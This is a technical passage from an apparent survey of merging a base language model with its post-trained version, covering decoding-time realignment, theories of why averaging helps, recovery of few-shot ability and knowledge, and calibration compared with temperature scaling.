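Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), a method from Liu and colleagues, avoids the linear approximation. At each step it runs both models on the text so far, takes a weighted average of their logits, with λ on the aligned model, and samples the next token from the result. This gives the exact mix for each next token but only approximates the mix over whole answers.

To see why, suppose an answer has two tokens, and both models give A and B equal probability as the first token. After A, the models make the same predictions for the second token. After B, one model gives two possible second tokens 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. A geometric mix of the complete answers at λ = 0.5 gives less weight to answers on which the models' predictions differ, so answers beginning with A get 62.5% of the probability. DeRa chooses the first token before the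 predictions differ, so it picks A half the time.

The approximation worked well in tests against models that Liu and colleagues retrained with different penalties. In one test, the reward depended only on whether a summary had the right length, and DeRa and the retrained models obtained similar rewards and a similar spread of lengths. In another, the models summarised Reddit posts and a larger language model judged the summaries. DeRa and retraining again mostly agreed, and both showed that the original penalty had been too strong. On a second measure, based on the probabilities the models gave to better and worse summaries, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened for λ above 1, where DeRa extrapolates beyond the aligned model.

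Liu and colleagues also applied DeRa to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. At λ = 0.5, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, was still close to its peak. They then retrained the model with the equivalent penalty, β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the mathematical ability the model had before DPO.

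Because DeRa takes twice the memory and time of a single model, Liu and colleagues also tried averaging Zephyr's weights. This worked but scored lower than averaging the logits. The gap suggests that the logits do not change quite linearly with the weights, even between two checkpoints separated only by DPO. A developer who gets a poor result from averaging weights could run DeRa at the same λ to find out whether the problem comes from using averaged weights to approximate averaged logits or from the mix itself.

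The approximation can fail badly outside the line between the two checkpoints. Hu and colleagues tried values of λ above 1, which exaggerate the change made by post-training. Accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 75.4% at λ = 1.1 to 10.3% at λ = 2. DeRa also produced incoherent text at high values of λ, although λ = 2 improved results on the Reddit summaries. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but the results fit the idea that performance is good only in a region around the two checkpoints.

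### The feature-diversity argument

Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging in terms of the features models rely on. To recognise a dog, one model might use the animal's shape and another the texture of its fur. In their simplified setting, two classifiers each use n features and share n_o of them. Each feature is weak, meaning that with probability p it points to a random class instead of the right one. A classifier adds up the evidence from its features. Its accuracy is F_p((1 − p)√n), where F_p is an increasing function, so using more features makes it more accurate.

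Proposition 5.1 compares two cases. In the first, the two classifiers' tasks have the same set of labels, and in the second they have no labels in common. If ξ⁽¹⁾ and ξ⁽²⁾ are the average gains in accuracy from merging the classifiers equally in each case, then:

ξ⁽¹⁾ − ξ⁽²⁾ = F_p(√2 (1 − p)n / √(n + n_o)) − F_p((1 − p)√n) ≥ 0

When the two classifiers have different sets of labels, the gain ξ⁽²⁾ is zero, because features for one set contain no information about the other. When the labels are the same, the gain depends on how many features the classifiers share. Suppose each uses 100 features. If they share none, the merged classifier is as accurate as one with 200 features. If they share 50, it is equivalent to one with about 133, and if they share all 100, there is no gain.

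The proof makes the strong assumptions that the features are orthogonal (pointing in unrelated directions), that the noise is small, and that each model consists of a choice of features followed by a linear classifier.

Another problem is that the formula is correct for averaging the two models' outputs but not, in general, for averaging their weights. Lin and colleagues define weight averaging as averaging both the choice of features and the classifier. A shared feature counts double in both, so it has four times the influence of an unshared one. The first argument of F_p then becomes √2 (1 − p)(n + n_o) / √(n + 7n_o). The two formulas agree when the models share no features or all of them. But with 50 shared features out of 100, the gain from averaging weights is zero, and with 70 it is slightly negative. The inequality therefore fails for weight averages when the overlap is large but incomplete.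 This matters for language models because a post-trained model probably shares most of its features with the model it came from.

Lin and colleagues extend the argument to language models by what they describe as an analogy. They treat ordinary language tests as one task and the RLHF reward as the other, although their language model generates text and has 26 layers. They reason that the early layers, which represent things like word meanings, should be useful for both tasks, so averaging those layers should help most. In their experiments, averaging only the early layers improved both the reward and the test scores. This result supports the prediction about layers, but it is also consistent with other explanations, and it doesn't fix the flaw in the proposition.

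### The flat-basin account

Hu and colleagues interpret their results in terms of the shape of the loss around a model's weights. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it quickly. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training drives a model into a sharp minimum with very confident outputs, while the base model lies in a broader, flatter one. Averaging the two models' weights would then move them back towards the flatter region, which earlier work associates with better calibration and generalisation.

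Weight averaging has also been compared to Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of many plausible models, weighted by how well each explains the data. Disagreement among the models lowers the confidence of the combined prediction. A single model with averaged weights can only approximate this.

The account is plausible, but Hu and colleagues present it as an interpretation and do not measure how sharp either minimum is. The base and post-trained models also minimise different losses on different data, so they are not two minima of the same loss. At the base model's weights, the pretraining loss could be flat while the instruction-following loss is steep. For the link between the two models, Hu and colleagues cite Frankle and colleagues, who tested pairs of image classifiers with the same training objective.

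Flatness is also not needed to explain why an average is less confident than the post-trained model. In the example above, the geometric mix lowered a 95% probability to 84% only because the base model's probability was lower.

### When an average beats both parents

The analyses above explain why an average might fall between its parents in accuracy, or lose less than expected. Averages that are more accurate than both parents, like those of WiSE-FT, are harder to explain. Hu and colleagues found such averages for several language models and acknowledge having no formal theory of why they keep appearing.

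Part of the explanation comes from considering a mix of the models' outputs. If both models rank the same answer first on a multiple-choice question, any geometric mix of their probabilities does too, so mixing can change the score only on questions where they disagree. Suppose the base model gives three options 50%, 45% and 5%, and the post-trained model gives them 5%, 45% and 50%. If the second option is right, both models are wrong, but their mix at λ = 0.5 gives it about 59%. The mix scores higher than both models when it gets enough of these disputed questions right, for example when each model tends to be more confident on the questions it answers correctly. We can't tell from this arithmetic how often that happens in real models, and the argument applies to averaged weights only as far as they behave like averaged outputs.

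Neyshabur and colleagues conjecture that the average of two fine-tuned models lies closer to the centre of their basin, where a model may generalise better. The conjecture might not hold for a base model and its post-trained version, which were trained on different data for different purposes. There is also less theory about merging models trained with reinforcement learning; *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) notes that theoretical explanations of merging have mostly covered models trained by SFT.

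*Will it Merge?* (2026) found that the base model's prior knowledge was the strongest predictor of whether a fine-tuned model would keep its performance when merged with others. Performance dropped less on tasks that the base model already did well. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that merging several fine-tuned versions of a model could outperform the base model and every one of those versions, but the result depended on the method. TIES-Merging, for example, scored close to the base model.

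*Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026) reports a failure that fits this pattern. It merged the base model Mistral-7B with an instruction-tuned model, but no method consistently beat the instruction-tuned model on the full versions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or MMLU (a general-knowledge test). The base model had solved only 6.7% of the GSM8K problems, against 36.8% for the instruction-tuned model, so merging it in could add little. Some merges did better on a sample of 100 questions, but the advantage disappeared on the full tests.

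## How much pretrained knowledge and few-shot ability returns

Lin and colleagues ran the first systematic test of weight averaging as a remedy for the alignment tax. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public, so they could test remedies that need it. After SFT, they used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simple form of RLHF, to train the model to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and they trained the language model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

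The tests covered question answering, reading comprehension and translation. The question-answering tests were multiple-choice, on school science (ARC), English exam passages (RACE) and everyday physical tasks (PIQA). Reading comprehension was tested on SQuAD and DROP, and translation from French to English. Unlike the other two, question answering improved at first as the reward rose, then fell.

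### Averaging against other remedies

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with most of the standard ways to limit forgetting:

| Remedy | How it limits forgetting | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses a model from partway through RLHF | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of 10 rounds |
| L1 and L2 penalties | Penalize changes to the weights, by absolute size (L1) or by square (L2) | Five strengths each |
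| LoRA | Trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed | Ranks (matrix sizes) from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalizes differences between the model's outputs and the SFT model's | Three strengths |
| KL penalty | Penalizes answers that the SFT model finds less probable (the β term in the RLHF objective) | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into the RLHF data | 0.25 to 4 times as much text as RLHF data |

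The first four remedies and averaging all reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward, so they should be compared by how much of the old ability each keeps at the same reward. Averaging kept more than nearly all the others. It also did better than a running average of the weights during RLHF, although a running average had matched the curve of averages in the WiSE-FT experiments on CLIP.

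Some of this advantage may come from how finely each method could be tuned. Early stopping had four settings and distillation three, and every new penalty strength requires another training run. With averaging, one run is enough to try any number of ratios, which is convenient but also makes it easier to find good points on the curve.

The comparison with the KL penalty used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. A larger penalty preserved some of the abilities that training would otherwise have removed, but weight averaging preserved more at the same reward. Liu and colleagues' result implies that the two methods would have given the same tradeoff between reward and retained abilities if PPO had reached its optimum and averaged weights behaved exactly like averaged outputs.

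PPO was probably far from its optimum. With penalties below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward. Lin and colleagues ran the final settings with three random seeds and kept the best model. Their result may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of training with PPO as to the merits of averaging.

Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on question answering and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that a small sample of pretraining text can't cover every ability worth keeping. Their largest replay set was four times the size of their 400-million-token RLHF data, so it had 1.6 billion tokens, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining. (The paper gives lower percentages, 0.01% and 0.03%, which don't match these token counts.) Replay at that level also makes the training data five times as large. A developer who has the pretraining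 data and cares mainly about reading comprehension might still prefer replay.

Most of these results appear only as curves, but there are exact scores for two Zephyr chat models. Averaging with different ratios for different layers raised their reading comprehension by 1.3 to 1.5 points, translation by 0.6 to 0.7, and question answering by 0.1 to 0.2. These gains are modest, and the baseline models had been through only one further stage of training after SFT.

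### Few-shot tasks in 18 models

İrsoy and colleagues tested nine evenly spaced ratios, from the base model to the post-trained one, on 21 datasets, with 1 to 20 worked examples in each prompt. The tasks included knowledge questions, common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. Several were finance tasks, such as classifying headlines and finding company names in a text.

The following table gives the scores for ten of the 18 models, averaged over all datasets:

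| Model | Base | Post-trained | Best score at any λ | λ of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 |
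| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 0.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 0.75 |

For 17 of the 18 models, interpolating the weights gave a higher score than either the base or the post-trained version. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, whose base version scored best. The gain over the better of the two versions averaged 1.3 points and was largest for Llama 3 8B, at 2.5 points. Eleven of the models peaked at λ = 0.5 or 0.625. The same interpolated versions were worse than the post-trained ones at answering open-ended requests.

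The count of 17 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it looks. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best ratio on the same questions they used to report the score, and seven of the nine ratios lie between the parents. If λ made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, one of those seven would still come first in about 14 of 18 models. The size of the gains is better evidence. OLMo 2 13B's gain of 0.4 points could easily be luck, but gains of around 2 points on an average over 21 datasets are hard to explain by chance.

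Post-training lowered few-shot performance in nine of the 18 pairs and raised it in the other nine. The best interpolation ratio was, on average, closer to the better model, with a mean of 0.39 where the base model scored higher and 0.63 where the post-trained model did.

The gain over a post-trained model can therefore include both recovery of performance lost in post-training and improvement over both parent models. For Llama 2 70B, the best averaged model scored 5.0 points higher than the post-trained model. Of these, 3.9 points brought the score back to the base model's level, and the other 1.1 were an improvement over both parents. The post-trained Llama 3.3 70B already outscored its base model, so the whole 1.4-point gain from averaging was an improvement over both.

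### Knowledge questions and mathematics

Hu and colleagues tested fewer models on harder benchmarks, and their results show more clearly what is lost at a lower λ. Besides MMLU-Pro, they used GPQA (graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine), BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, 23 tasks that need several steps of reasoning) and the hardest problems from MATH (high-school competition problems). Prompts contained three to five worked examples, except for GPQA, which had none.

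For the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, with SLERP, the accuracies in % were:

| λ | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 34.7 | 54.3 | 16.3 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 35.7 | 57.8 | 26.6 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 35.3 | 61.1 | 38.8 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 62.7 | 46.8 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 33.6 | 62.9 | 52.9 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8 | 33.6 | 63.3 | 55.8 |

Post-training lowered this model's MMLU-Pro score by 2.5 points but more than tripled its MATH score. At λ = 0.4, the averaged model beats the post-trained model by 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro and the base model by 1.9, but it loses 17 points on MATH. At λ = 0.8, the MMLU-Pro gain shrinks to 2.3 points and the MATH loss to about 3.

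BBH falls between these two patterns. It improves with post-training, but mostly early on the path. At λ = 0.4, the averaged model has about three quarters of the gain on BBH, compared with 57% of the gain on MATH. The GPQA scores are too close together to support any conclusion. The reported percentages imply a test of 1,192 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Post-training may change a model in two ways. It can obscure knowledge from pretraining, so that the model answers a question wrongly even though the relevant information is still in its weights. It can also add skills that the base model barely had, such as writing out a long solution without losing track. Averaging the two models' weights would then undo part of both changes, recovering some of the obscured knowledge but weakening the added skills.

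The recovery alone doesn't prove that the post-trained model still had the knowledge, because an average also contains some of the base model. Averages close to the post-trained model are better evidence. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 49.4% on MMLU-Pro as a base model and 47.8% after post-training, but its average at λ = 0.9 scored 49.8%. Undoing a tenth of the change in the weights was enough to pass the base model's score, which would be hard to explain if post-training had erased the knowledge.

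The subject of a test also doesn't determine which pattern it will follow. Gemma 3 lost accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but post-training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on it from 32.7% to 37.7%, perhaps through practice with exam questions. No SLERP average of the Llama models did better than the post-trained model. The scores of the base and post-trained models are a better guide than the benchmark's subject. If the post-trained model is far ahead on a test, as it is on MATH for both Gemma 3 and Llama, a lower λ will probably reduce accuracy.

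The result is harder to predict when the two parent models score about the same. Qwen2.5-3B scored 32.1% on MMLU-Pro before post-training and 32.8% after, yet the interpolated model at λ = 0.9 scored 37.8%. This could happen if the parents got different questions right.

Hu and colleagues conclude that merging becomes more effective as models grow. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest gain over the post-trained model on MMLU-Pro was under 1 point for the 4-billion-parameter model with linear averaging and more than 4 points for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. The Qwen2.5 models don't follow this pattern, with largest gains of about 1 point at 1.5 billion parameters, 5 at 3 billion and 3 at 7 billion. Three or four sizes per family are too few to separate the effect of scale from differences in how each model was trained.

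### Do the gains come from the format of the answers?

A post-trained model can lose points without knowing less, simply because it writes longer answers. Many of these datasets use an F1 score, which compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference words that appear in the model's answer, and

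F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging a fine-tuned model with its base could raise its F1 score by making its answers shorter, without restoring any knowledge. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". A model that writes "Paris" gets an F1 of 1. A model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/5, because the scoring program ignores "the" and counts five words. Its F1 is 0.33, although its answer is equally correct.

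This could account for part of the few-shot gains. İrsoy and colleagues say that post-training encourages long, conversational replies, which are a nuisance in tasks with short answers. They score 11 of their 21 datasets only on text the model writes, eight only on the probabilities it gives to the listed options, and two by both methods, keeping the higher score. Most of the prompts also end with the label "Answer:", which is closer to the text of a web page than to a chat.

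Lin and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Scores on reading comprehension and translation, where the model writes its answers, fell throughout RLHF, while scores on question answering, where it chooses between options, rose at first. In the two Zephyr models, averaging also restored much more of the performance on tests with written answers. But reading comprehension and translation could also be skills that are easier to lose, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

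Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) provide more direct evidence that the prompt matters. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, they combined the lower layers of a post-trained model with the upper layers of its base model, without averaging any weights, and gave every model plain prompts with no chat template. With these prompts, the post-trained Qwen2.5 scored below its base model on Japanese-to-English translation and on summarization, and every spliced model scored above the post-trained one.

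Sumita and colleagues think the missing template was the likely reason. If so, part of the apparent recovery in ability comes from the base model handling plain prompts better. The post-trained Llama 2 did not have this problem, and its spliced models generally improved as they took more layers from it, so the effect of the format seems to vary between models.

Hu and colleagues scored MMLU-Pro using the probabilities of the ten options. The model didn't have to write anything, so verbosity can't explain the gains. An unfamiliar prompt could still distort those probabilities, and some of the Qwen2.5 results look suspicious for this reason. The 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score rises by 13.2 points between λ = 0 and λ = 0.9, then by another 13.2 points between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro accuracy rises until λ = 0.9, then falls by 5 points between there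 and λ = 1.

These abrupt jumps could be real changes in a model's behaviour, but they would also appear if the post-trained models and the averages had received their prompts in different formats. The 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-3B is therefore less trustworthy than it seems.

Gemma 3 12B shows no such break on MMLU-Pro. Hu and colleagues also tested this model slightly beyond the post-trained end, and its accuracy declines smoothly from 42.1% at λ = 0.8 to 41.4%, 39.8%, 38.4% and 36.7% at λ = 1.2. If the answer format had changed at λ = 1, accuracy would probably have shown a visible break there. Gemma 3 is therefore the best evidence for a gain in knowledge that doesn't depend on how the model writes its answers.

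Anyone considering an averaged model for few-shot work can easily check whether its advantage is only a matter of answer format by running the post-trained model on the same questions, with its own chat template and a request for short answers. If this closes the gap between the two models, a better prompt is enough, and it keeps all the skills that post-training added. If the gap remains, averaging is probably changing more than the format.

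### Newer open-weight models

Later models may have less to recover. Among Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, the best interpolated model beat the post-trained model's few-shot average by 5.0 points for Llama 2, 3.8 for Llama 3, 1.5 for Llama 3.1 and 1.4 for Llama 3.3. The gap shrank because post-training improved. The post-trained model scored below its base for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but above it for Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. The interpolated model's gain over the better of its two parents did not shrink in the same way, at 1.1, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.4 points respectively.

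İrsoy and colleagues note that Meta averaged checkpoints when it made Llama 3.3, so the released model may already include some of the benefit. They suggest that developers could routinely finish post-training by moving the weights slightly back towards the base model.

Work from late 2026 applies averaging to newer models for a narrower purpose, which is to protect a model's general abilities while it learns a specialty. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes two searches over mixing ratios for models adapted to Wolof, a West African language. The first, after SFT, led to λ = 0.6. The second, after a further DPO stage, led to equal shares of the original, SFT and DPO models. The DPO preference data contained no Wolof, so the second mix had to protect the newly learned language as well as the older abilities.

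*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) uses λ = 0.5 for most of its merges of customer-support models. It also tests ratios from 0 to 1 on a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to identify the outcomes of calls, and scores each merged model on that task and three others. In both papers, the training between the checkpoints taught one language or a narrow kind of work, so these ratios may not suit merging a base model with a general assistant.

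## How calibration changes along the path

Post-training moves accuracy on knowledge questions a few points up or down, but it damages calibration much more consistently. Hu and colleagues measured both on MMLU-Pro for seven pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 27 billion weights. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the post-trained versions. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose less, from 0.059 to 0.191.

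### Inflated confidence

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B answered 39.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly with an ECE of 0.533, so its average confidence was about 93%. The base model answered 42.4% correctly, and its average confidence was within about two points of its accuracy. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, answered 14.2% of these ten-option questions correctly after post-training, and its average confidence was about 80%.

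Hu and colleagues plotted model confidence on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Post-training raised the Gemma 3 models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90%, but accuracy hardly changed. It went from 34.7% to 33.6% in the 12-billion-parameter model and from 35.0% to 36.2% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found the same pattern with a different measure. They computed how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answer options, from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (all options equal). On MMLU, post-training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on this measure from 0.430 to 0.131, while its accuracy barely changed (71.8% to 71.7%).

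### Earlier findings on which stage does the damage

Researchers knew about this overconfidence before anyone tried to repair it by averaging weights. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had documented a higher ECE after post-training. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated which stage was responsible. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs, either on Alpaca, which consists of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, or on conversations written by volunteers.

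Calibration generally got worse with more epochs. Training on Alpaca harmed it more than training on the volunteers' conversations, possibly because Alpaca's examples resemble one another. LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, limited the damage. RLHF after SFT made no significant difference, but Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for that stage, so this result may reflect gentle training more than RLHF itself.

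The harm from SFT seems to conflict with *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which predicts that SFT preserves calibration because its loss is proper. But that prediction applies only to data similar to the training data, and Zhu and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small dataset, then tested the model on other tasks. If SFT does cause part of the drop in calibration, the base model is the safer earlier checkpoint to use for preserving it.

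### ECE at each mixing ratio

The following table gives the MMLU-Pro ECEs that Hu and colleagues obtained with SLERP:

| Model | λ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.024 | 0.163 | 0.272 | 0.468 | 0.527 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.265 | 0.395 | 0.430 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.037 | 0.156 | 0.219 | 0.312 | 0.341 | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.055 | 0.089 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.172 | 0.33 |
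| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.122 | 0.224 | 0.267 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.063 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.231 | 0.277 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.191 |

For Gemma 3 12B, ECE rises almost in proportion to λ over the first half of the path, reaching 47% of its total increase at λ = 0.5. Measured by ECE alone, averaging the weights gives a roughly linear trade-off. The overall trade-off is better than linear because accuracy peaks in the middle of the path.

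At λ = 0.5, Gemma 3 12B has an ECE 0.268 lower than the post-trained model's. About 0.225 of this drop comes from lower confidence and the remaining 0.043 from higher accuracy.

Averaging removes much more of the increase in ECE for some model families than for others. At λ = 0.5, it removes 53% to 60% of the increase for the Gemma models, about 80% for the Qwen models and all of it for Llama. At λ = 0.9, where the averaged model keeps more of its ability to follow instructions, it removes 19% to 31% for Gemma, 45% to 57% for Qwen and 96% for Llama.

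Recovery is therefore only partial for most models at the ratios a developer would want to use. Gemma 3 12B at λ = 0.8 still has an average confidence of about 82% on a test where it gets 42% of the questions right. This is better than 93%, but still too far above the model's accuracy to be reliable.

Averaging made calibration worse in one case, raising Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on GPQA from 0.347 after post-training to 0.379 at λ = 0.9. Linear interpolation and DARE-TIES gave similar figures, so the merging method was not the cause. The base model's ECE on this test was 0.183, so it was a poor source of calibration.

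### The jump just before λ = 1

In all seven models, much more than a tenth of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE) occurs in the last tenth of the path, from λ = 0.9 to 1. The ECE of Gemma 3 12B rises by 0.035 between λ = 0.8 and 0.9, by 0.103 between 0.9 and 1, and by only 0.015 between 1 and 1.1. For Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the whole increase occurs in the last tenth, although accuracy is 37.7% at both λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

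Averaging the logits would not normally produce such a jump. Suppose both models choose the same option, the base model with 42% confidence and the post-trained model with 93%. If they divide the remaining probability among the other options in the same proportions, averaging their logits at λ = 0.9 gives a confidence of about 91%. The weight-averaged Gemma 3 12B model had a mean confidence of about 84%.

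The jump could still be real, or it could come from the mismatch in prompt formats that may also explain some of the Qwen accuracy scores. Gemma's accuracy shows no matching jump, which is evidence against a format change, but a new format could change a model's confidence without changing which option it prefers.

Comparing the merging program's output at λ = 1 with the released post-trained model would help settle this, because the two have the same weights. If their ECEs differ, the test setup or the accompanying files must be responsible. Until someone runs this comparison, Llama's near-complete recovery at λ = 0.9 is weaker evidence than the gradual decline in the Gemma averages.

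### Temperature scaling as a cheaper remedy

An obvious objection is that a developer could fix overconfidence without touching the weights. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, divides every logit z by the same number τ, the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A temperature τ above 1 flattens the probabilities. If a model gives four options 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%, a temperature of 3 changes them to about 57%, 18%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The usual method is to choose the τ that minimises the average negative log probability of the right answer on questions with known answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gives an example of how much correction a model may need, reporting a best temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about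 latitude.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted a temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, which reduced the average ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.098, or by 59%. Averaging the same model's weights with the base model's at λ = 0.5 reduced its ECE on MMLU-Pro by 50%. Because the tests differ, these figures don't show which method is better, but they give no reason to think that averaging calibrates better.

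Hu and colleagues did not run temperature scaling on any of their models, so they answer the objection only by argument. Their best argument concerns accuracy. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which never changes which option has the highest logit, so the model gives the same answers. Averaging can correct some wrong answers, but this is an advantage only on tests where the average is more accurate than the post-trained model, such as MMLU-Pro for Gemma 3 12B. On MATH, the same average would lose accuracy that temperature scaling would keep.

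They also point out that temperature scaling adjusts confidence without improving the text a model writes. This is true of a temperature fitted to multiple-choice options, and it matters more to someone who also wants better or more varied writing than to someone who only needs a reliable confidence figure.

A related limit affects systems that send low-confidence answers to a person. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model's stated confidences were so inflated that the best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed values between 50% and 100% to between 50% and about 62%. The order of the answers by confidence stayed the same, so if the system still answered the same number of questions, it would answer the same ones and make the same mistakes.

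With more than two options, applying a temperature can slightly reorder questions by confidence, but it isn't designed to improve the order. The work of Hu and colleagues doesn't make clear whether averaging improves the order, because ECE doesn't measure ranking.

### How much labelled data temperature scaling needs

Hu and colleagues also object that temperature scaling needs labelled questions for each task, whereas averaging needs none. The standard method does need them, but Luo and colleagues fit the temperature without labels, by choosing the τ that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

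Doing this on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose the post-trained model picks option C and the base model gives C only 10%. That 10% is the weaker model's estimate of how often C is right, and it may be too low. With four options, no finite temperature can bring the probability of the post-trained model's top choice below 25%, so such a question pushes τ towards infinity. Luo and colleagues therefore used only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.

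On MMLU, this method reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B to 0.086, slightly below the 0.098 from temperature scaling with labels. The post-trained model doesn't have to be derived from the base model. With Gemma 3 12B's base model as the reference, the method reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. Weight averaging is impossible for GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't release its weights.

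Later work extends this idea. *DiCal* (2026) comes close to temperature scaling with labels, and *SupportCal* (2026) found that bringing back some of the questions on which the models disagree can improve calibration, but bringing back nearly all of them reduces the benefit. *Thermometer* (2024) instead trains a separate model to predict the right temperature for a new, unlabelled task.

The objection about labels also applies partly to averaging. A developer can use λ = 0.5 without labelled questions, but needs them to choose λ by its ECE or to check that calibration has improved.

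*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) found that temperature scaling had moderate or inconsistent benefits across three model families. It is still a sensible first step for a developer who needs only better probabilities on one kind of question, because it takes minutes to fit and does not change instruction following or refusals. Someone who averages weights for other reasons can apply it to the averaged model afterwards.

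### A side-by-side test and EpiCaR

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) report experimental results for both remedies in *EPICAR*, along with a method that builds calibration into training. They started from STaR, in which a model writes solutions to problems and then trains on those that reach the right answer. Because STaR discards the wrong solutions, the model never learns what its own errors look like.

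In EpiCaR, the method of Yeom and colleagues, the model still trains on its correct solutions. It is also given every solution, right or wrong, followed by the question of whether the answer is correct, and learns to reply "yes" or "no". Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on problems from MATH. They defined confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so their ECEs are not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues.

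The table shows the ECEs on MATH. When averaging the base and STaR models, Yeom and colleagues chose the ratio that best combined accuracy and calibration. They fitted temperatures on 500 labelled problems excluded from the final test.

| Model | Base | STaR | STaR, averaged with base | STaR with temperature | EpiCaR | EpiCaR with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.515 | 0.871 | 0.532 |
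| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.344 | 0.108 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.381 | 0.415 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.297 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.190 | 0.117 | 0.131 | 0.088 |

Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than averaging for all six STaR models. The comparison is a poor test of averaging, though, because STaR had barely changed the ECE of most of these models, leaving little to undo. Averaging also can't produce a model much better calibrated than the two it combines when both are badly calibrated, as the Llama models were.

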